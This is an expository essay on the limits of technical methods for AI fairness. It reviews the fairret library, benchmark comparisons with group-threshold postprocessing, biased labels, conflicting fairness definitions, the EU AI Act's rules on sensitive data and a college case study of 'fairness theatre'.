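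The fairret package has had some use outside Ghent. The Idiap Research Institute's *Source code for mednet.models.losses*, part of a library for medical images, wraps fairret's Norm term so that users can combine it with an ordinary loss. But the project is still small, with 38 downloads in the month before the August 2025 count. On the package's page, under the heading "AI fairness != fairness", Buyl and colleagues warn that such tools are limited in how far they can make real decisions fair.

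### Fair scores can still give unfair decisions

fairret works on soft scores because a hard yes or no has no useful gradient. Yet a model can have perfectly equal average scores and still make very unequal decisions. Suppose every man scores 0.35, while half the women score 0.60 and the other half 0.10. Both groups average 0.35. If the employer accepts everybody above 0.5, half the women get in and none of the men do.

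The employer could avoid the problem by accepting each person at random, with a probability equal to their score, but few organisations want to decide that way. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest using a steeper function to turn the network's raw outputs into scores, which moves the scores closer to 0 and 1. But if the function is too steep, the gradient vanishes and training stalls.

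In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) measured how much this matters by running ten methods on six datasets. They tested four preprocessing methods, five inprocessing methods (including fairret's Norm and Kullback-Leibler projection) and one postprocessing method, Error Parity, which sets a separate threshold for each group. They fixed a limit on unfairness and checked which method performed best within it, rather than looking for an overall winner. They did this separately for soft scores and hard decisions, and for different ways of grouping people.

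The results they discuss in most detail come from ACSPublicCoverage, a US census dataset of 1.1 million people where the task is to predict who has public health insurance. The sensitive attributes are sex, age and race. On soft scores, the fairret projection kept its AUROC at 81.2%, the same as a model with no correction, under every limit listed for demographic parity and equal opportunity. For combinations of attributes, the strictest demographic parity limit was 0.20, well below the uncorrected model's violation of 0.48. Error Parity had a much lower AUROC on soft scores, under 70%, because it outputs only yes or no and loses the ranking within each answer.

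The order reversed on hard decisions. The table shows accuracy when demographic parity must hold for sex, age and race separately. A limit of 0.10 means no group's acceptance rate may differ from the overall rate by more than 10% of that rate. Exponentiated Gradient is an inprocessing method that trains a series of classifiers on reweighted data.

| Limit on the violation | fairret (Norm and projection) | Exponentiated Gradient | Error Parity |
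|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Not met | 49.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.30 | Not met | 72.3% | 78.3% |
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.9% |

An uncorrected model had an accuracy of 78.8%, which is 1.3 percentage points higher than Error Parity's accuracy when it met the strictest limit. None of the other six methods met the two stricter limits either. "Not met" covers only the values of λ that Defrance and colleagues tried, and a stronger penalty might have let fairret meet a stricter limit. Still, someone who trained with fairret, saw equal average scores and then applied a threshold of 0.5 could easily make decisions that fail the test.

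The fairness of the scores matters more if a caseworker weighs each score with other information. If a program accepts everybody above a threshold, only the fairness of the decisions matters.

### Is postprocessing enough?

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argue more broadly for postprocessing. They claim that a developer who wants equal error rates should train the most accurate model available without considering fairness, then choose a threshold for each group. If they are right, there is little reason to use a regularizer like fairret to equalize error rates.

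Their argument starts from two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers often gave the competing methods different underlying models, so a new method could do better because its model was better. They also compared postprocessing that enforced exact equality with methods that enforced only approximate equality, which is easier to achieve and reduces accuracy less.

Cruz and Hardt correct for the first flaw with a step they call unprocessing. Suppose a fairness method produces model B, which is fairer but less accurate than an ordinary model A, so neither is clearly better. Unprocessing gives B new group thresholds, chosen only for accuracy, which shows how good its underlying scores are. If A is still more accurate, adjusting A's thresholds until it is as fair as B should give a model at least as accurate as B. For the second flaw, they wrote the Error Parity software, which can enforce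 equality to any chosen tolerance.

Cruz and Hardt trained about 11,000 models on six datasets, using four standard kinds of model alone and in combination with five fairness methods. In every case, postprocessing the single most accurate model matched or beat all the others at every level of equalized odds. A theoretical reason to expect this is that if a model's scores are close to the best possible predictions, choosing thresholds for each group is close to the best way to equalise error rates. Theorists have constructed exceptions, and Buyl and De Bie's objection that postprocessing can greatly reduce accuracy is also theoretical, but Cruz and Hardt found no such case in their data.

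This is strong evidence for equalized odds on tables of census and survey data, but fairret was not among the five methods tested, and the evidence does not cover images or text. ABCFair adds some support, since Error Parity also did best there on demographic parity for hard decisions. fairret has another disadvantage on tabular data because it needs a model that PyTorch can train by gradients, and the most accurate models in all five census tasks were gradient-boosted decision trees. But in three of those tasks, the most accurate model had been trained with a fairness method, so such methods can sometimes improve the scores that postprocessing starts from.

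*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes postprocessing as a standard tool for error-rate constraints, often used as a first step before other goals. But it requires knowing every applicant's group and setting a separate threshold for each group, and exact equality of error rates can require deciding some cases at random. A model trained with fairret needs the sensitive attribute only during training and applies one rule to everybody. This is a good reason to accept a worse trade-off from fairret where the law or a lack of data rules out separate thresholds.

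### What happens when the labels are less biased

All the accuracy figures above depend on the labels in the data. Defrance and colleagues also used a dataset of 856 pupils with two labels each: whether the pupil succeeded at school, and a person's guess about whether they would, based on some of the pupil's details. They trained classifiers on the guesses, as an employer might train on recruiters' opinions, and tested them against both labels. The sensitive attributes were sex and parents' education.

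Measured against the guesses, fairer models were less accurate, which is the usual trade-off. Measured against the actual outcomes, fairness and accuracy rose together.

The opening example, in which recruiters labelled 50 men and 20 women "qualified", shows how both can be true. Suppose again that the 35 highest-ranked people of each gender really were qualified. As the employer increases λ, the accepted group moves from the recruiters' choice towards parity.

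| Whom the employer accepts | Accuracy against the recruiters' labels | Accuracy against true qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Best 50 men, best 20 women | 100% | 85% |
| Best 45 men, best 25 women | 95% | 90% |
| Best 35 men, best 35 women | 85% | 100% |

Each step towards parity undoes some of the recruiters' mistakes, which lowers accuracy in the middle column and raises it in the last. But if the recruiters had been right, parity would lower accuracy on the true labels too.

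Defrance and colleagues also report that the methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the actual outcomes. The example doesn't fully explain this, because among rules that satisfy parity, taking the best 35 of each group is as accurate as any on the recruiters' labels and the most accurate on the true ones. Perhaps the methods that did best on the guesses also reproduced more of the guessers' mistakes about individual pupils. If the finding holds up, it is a problem for most of the field, including fairret's own experiments, because researchers usually rank methods by that trade-off on labels that may be biased.

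The evidence so far comes from one small dataset. Exam results and other school outcomes can also be biased, and Defrance and colleagues accept this by calling the second set of labels only less biased. They want more datasets with two sets of labels, but these are rare because they require both a biased judgement and a more trustworthy outcome for the same people. An employer, for example, never learns how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

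## What are the inherent limitations of AI fairness, and does the argument hold?

In "Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness" (2024), Buyl and De Bie collected other researchers' criticisms of methods like their own. They argue that technical methods can guarantee fairness only under strong, unrealistic assumptions. The field therefore cannot reach its goal on its own, but they still consider the methods valuable as part of broader solutions. They list eight limitations, which they call "inherent" because AI research alone cannot remove them.

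### No ground truth

Many fairness notions compare a model's decisions with the right answers, but the data often contain only a substitute for those answers. In predictive policing, for example, "arrested" stands in for "committed a crime". If the police patrol one group more heavily, its arrest rate goes up even if its members don't commit more crimes.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people offend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that the police arrest 50 of the offenders in the first and 20 in the second. A perfect model would flag all 100 offenders in each. If only arrested people count as offenders, its false positive rate is 5.3% in the first neighbourhood (50 of 950) and 8.2% in the second (80 of 980), so it appears biased against the second. A model that flags only the people the police arrest would look perfectly fair, although it misses 50 offenders in the first neighbourhood and 80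 in the second.

One reply is to model the bias explicitly. In *ProbLog4Fairness*, which Buyl co-wrote, the user writes a short program specifying, for instance, how often recruiters turn down qualified women. The classifier predicts who is really qualified, the program converts that prediction into the label a biased recruiter would give, and training compares the result with the recorded label. If the bias was only in the labels, the user can then discard the program and keep the classifier.

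If the bias rates are zero in the opening example, the recruiters' labels imply that 50 men and 20 women are qualified. But if the recruiters rejected 43% of qualified women and accepted 23% of unqualified men, the same labels imply 35 qualified people of each gender. The labels fit both assumptions, so the bias rates have to come from background knowledge or from a small sample with both biased and unbiased labels.

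In a synthetic test with a true bias rate of 30%, the method did best when the user entered the correct rate, and small errors in that rate did little harm. On the dataset of 856 pupils, it outperformed competing methods when measured against the actual results, but the competitors looked better against the biased guesses.

### Sorting people into groups

Individual fairness avoids groups altogether. But it needs an unbiased test of which people are similar, and anyone with such a test could use it to build an unbiased classifier directly. Most researchers therefore compare group averages, which can hide discrimination. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and accepts these numbers:

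| | Lighter-skinned | Darker-skinned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| Women | 80 | 20 | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | |

Applicants' chances show no difference by gender or skin tone when each is checked separately, but lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women have only a quarter of the other applicants' chance.

Checking every combination of traits would reveal this, but each added yes-or-no trait doubles the number of groups. Ten traits give 1,024 groups, so 10,000 applicants would average about ten per group. Even if every applicant had a 50% chance of acceptance, about 11% of groups of ten would have an acceptance rate of 20% or less, or 80% or more, by luck.

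Averages can also suggest discrimination that a comparison by department does not confirm. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but women had more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Buyl and De Bie write that women had the higher acceptance rate in every department they show except C and D. The exceptions were C and E, since department D admitted 35% of women and 33% of men. The error does not affect their point that the choice of groups can change the conclusion.

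Some traits do not fit into categories. fairret accepts probabilities and numbers as well as categories, but somebody still has to supply them. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six fairness methods on the records of 168,550 students at an Ontario college. A single "Unknown" gender category combined non-binary students, students who had declined to answer and missing entries. It had only 154 members, and none of the six methods served them well.

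### The need for sensitive data

The need for the sensitive attribute conflicts with privacy, and people may not want to disclose traits that others have used against them. Buyl and De Bie noted that the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal when they wrote their article, would allow developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias.

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024 with this permission in Article 10(5). An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since moved the permission to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026 and extend the legal basis for using such data.

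The permission covers what EU data protection law calls special categories, such as ethnic origin, political opinions and health. Gender and age are not among them, so the employer in the opening example could compare men and women under the ordinary rules for personal data. *Article 4a* lets providers of high-risk systems process special-category data "exceptionally" and only as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. The law firm DLA Piper explains that providers must meet several conditions at once, including that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology law, lists an extension of the permission to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system.

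EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Omnibus for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. It also notes that key obligations for many high-risk systems will now apply only from 2 December 2027. Developers are therefore already allowed to use sensitive data to check for bias, though many are not yet required to check for it.

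The law has eased this limitation, but it cannot make people disclose their traits. At the Ontario college, only 47% of students had a recorded answer on whether they were the first generation in their family to enter higher education, so McConvey and colleagues could not check how the system treated first-generation students.

### No universal definition

US courts have used a tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news outlet ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not re-arrested, black defendants had received higher risk scores than white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its scores predicted re-arrest equally well for both groups. It relied on calibration, which means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group.

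Both claims can be true. Suppose the police later re-arrest 60% of the people with a high score and 20% of those with a low score, whichever group they belong to.

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 75 people, 45 re-arrests | 25 people, 15 re-arrests |
| Low score | 25 people, 5 re-arrests | 75 people, 15 re-arrests |
| High scores among people without a re-arrest | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

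The scores are calibrated, but if re-arrest is a reliable sign of guilt, an innocent member of group A is about four times as likely to get a high score. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, by one of the researchers who proved the general result, explains that the conflict disappears only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The proof does not depend on who makes the prediction, so it also applies to a judge estimating risk without a computer.

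In *Maximal Fairness* (2023), Defrance and De Bie examined which of seven fairness notions a classifier can satisfy together when making yes-or-no decisions about two groups. They called a combination possible if, for a range of unequal base rates, it leaves the numbers of correct and incorrect decisions some room to vary. All 21 pairs and 5 of the 35 sets of three met this condition, but no set of four did. This gives twelve maximal sets, to which no further notion can be added: the five sets of three and the seven pairs not contained in any of them.

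Some of these sets allow a useful classifier. In the opening example, the employer could accept 50 men, 40 of them qualified, and 20 women, 16 of them qualified. The true positive rate and precision would then both be 80% for each gender. Each gender would also have as many false negatives as false positives, so the decisions would satisfy equal opportunity, predictive parity and treatment equality.

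But the twelve sets also include demographic parity combined with equalized odds, which is possible in the opening example only if the employer's decisions are no better than a lottery. Buyl and De Bie dismiss such cases as trivial in their later article. Defrance and De Bie include this combination because their definition does not require a classifier to do better than chance. So fewer than twelve of the maximal sets are useful, and someone still has to choose between them. Buyl and De Bie cite research in which people disagreed about what was fair and were strongly influenced by whether they benefited.

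### When optimising for fairness backfires

Favier and Calders (2024) go further in *Cherry on the Cake*, arguing that developers should stop treating fairness as something to optimise. They are concerned about cherry-picking, in which a model accepts a weaker candidate over a stronger one from the same group only because this makes the group statistics match.

Suppose a university admits 50 men, 40 of whom graduate, and 16 women, all of whom graduate. Predictive parity requires the same precision (the share of admitted students who graduate) for both groups, here 80%. The university could lower its threshold for women, which would admit more good students along with some who drop out. It could also reach 80% (16 of 20) by admitting four more women who are almost certain to drop out, which helps nobody.

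Favier and Calders prove that, for fairness notions based on a quality measure such as precision, every optimal model cherry-picks in some cases. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, they prove that there is always an optimal model that does not cherry-pick, and that separate thresholds for each group can produce it. Their objection is therefore strong against predictive parity, which fairret also offers, but much weaker against the two notions that the Ghent experiments mostly target.

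The proof also does not show how often cherry-picking happens. Favier and Calders expect it to be fairly common, because data on minorities are often poorer, but they did not measure it. They recommend training a well-calibrated classifier first and then correcting for bias as an explicit policy. This approach, which is close to Cruz and Hardt's advice, still requires someone to decide what the policy should achieve.

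### Blind spots and portability

A fairness method can correct only the biases that its developers know about. Buyl and De Bie quote a technology worker who said that developers learn of a problem when "someone raises hell online". A model can also become unfair after deployment if the population it is used on changes, so they call for continuous monitoring.

An experiment in *ProbLog4Fairness* shows that much of the bias in a dataset can remain when a developer knows about only one of its sources. The classifier had to recognise whether people in photographs had their mouths slightly open, but the labels contained errors related to three other attributes: smiling, high cheekbones and blurred images. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for any one of them.

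Fairness methods are hard to move between settings because the right definition of fairness, the relevant groups and the available data all depend on the setting. *BiMi Sheets* addresses this with documentation, and its website offered 24 completed sheets at launch. Defrance and colleagues examined the documentation for 20 methods in five toolkits. For 13 of them, they could not find a clear statement of whether the method handles anything beyond two-valued sensitive attributes. They also found nothing on which types of dataset their own library, fairret, supports, and only an expert could work out from its example notebooks whether it guarantees fairness.

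Such gaps waste users' time. McConvey and colleagues had planned to test a seventh method, but found that it accepts only two groups, while their data had four age categories. They estimated that even a two-group comparison would take months of computing time. They could have learned this earlier from a good information sheet, although the method would still have been unsuitable.

### When the model is only part of the decision

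In high-stakes settings, a person usually makes the final decision, so fair scores can still lead to unfair decisions. Buyl and De Bie describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants saw an algorithm's risk estimates for defendants awaiting trial and then judged the risk themselves. On average, they rated black defendants as riskier than the algorithm did, and white defendants as less risky.

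This also weakens one technical answer to the COMPAS dispute. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a way to combine calibrated scores with equal error rates in the final decisions. The method works only if the human decision-maker simply applies a threshold to the score, which Green and Chen's participants did not do.

The last limitation is that fairness methods can be abused. A company can choose the definition of fairness that suits its business, a label that favours one group, or categories that hide discrimination. It can also use the need for sensitive data as an excuse for more surveillance.

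The tests by McConvey and colleagues suggest that similar harm can occur without bad intentions. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will complete their programmes, and advisers contact those predicted not to. The college usually cannot inspect or change the model, so it can only adjust the predictions. McConvey and colleagues built a replica of one such system, applied the six methods to its predictions and measured the results on 42,138 students.

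Two of the methods, as implemented, treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. One of these methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 95.6%. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share predicted to succeed, whom advisers would not have contacted, rose from 56% to 77%.

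Another method predicted success for more than 90% of women and more than 90% of men, which almost equalised their true positive rates, at 99.8% and 99.5%. But among women who did not complete their programmes, the share it wrongly predicted would succeed rose from 56% to 84%. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", meaning that the figures on the college's dashboard look fairer while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

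Some of the failures came from the researchers' own choices. One method would have flagged about half of all students, far more than advisers could help, because the researchers had set it to predict success for 50% of each group. Setting that rate to 82%, the model's original average, would have flagged fewer than one in five. The study also covers only one college and a replica of its system. It is good evidence that careless use of these methods can do harm, but weaker evidence that adjusting a purchased model's outputs cannot work.

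### Which limitations are really inherent?

Buyl and De Bie concede that many of these limitations apply to fairness in general, not only to AI. The table shows whether human decision-makers also face each limitation and what might reduce it.

| Limitation | Do people deciding without AI face it? | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| No ground truth | Yes | Outcomes that do not depend on the biased judgement |
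| Sorting people into groups | Partly; they can consider each case, but a check for discrimination still compares groups | More data, though small groups remain hard to assess |
| Need for sensitive data | Only when someone checks their decisions | Legal permission, and safeguards that people trust |
| No universal definition | Yes | Open debate about the choice, which does not remove the conflict |
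| Blind spots | Yes | Monitoring and a way for people to complain |
| Lack of portability | Less, because they can adapt to a new setting | Better documentation and more flexible tools |
| Limited power over the decision | No, this comes from using AI as one part of a larger process | Testing the whole process, including the people |
| Openness to abuse | Yes, but mathematics can make it harder to spot | Independent audits and penalties |

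The thesis holds up well, because every guarantee discussed here depends on labels, groups or a definition that the method cannot justify. But "inherent" is too strong a word for the need for sensitive data and the lack of portability, since law and documentation have already eased both somewhat.

The article also doesn't compare fair classifiers with human decision-making. An employer who gives up on a fair classifier goes back to recruiters, who also lack a ground truth and have their own blind spots. Whether the classifier helps depends on how fair hiring is with and without it, and the article provides no evidence on that.
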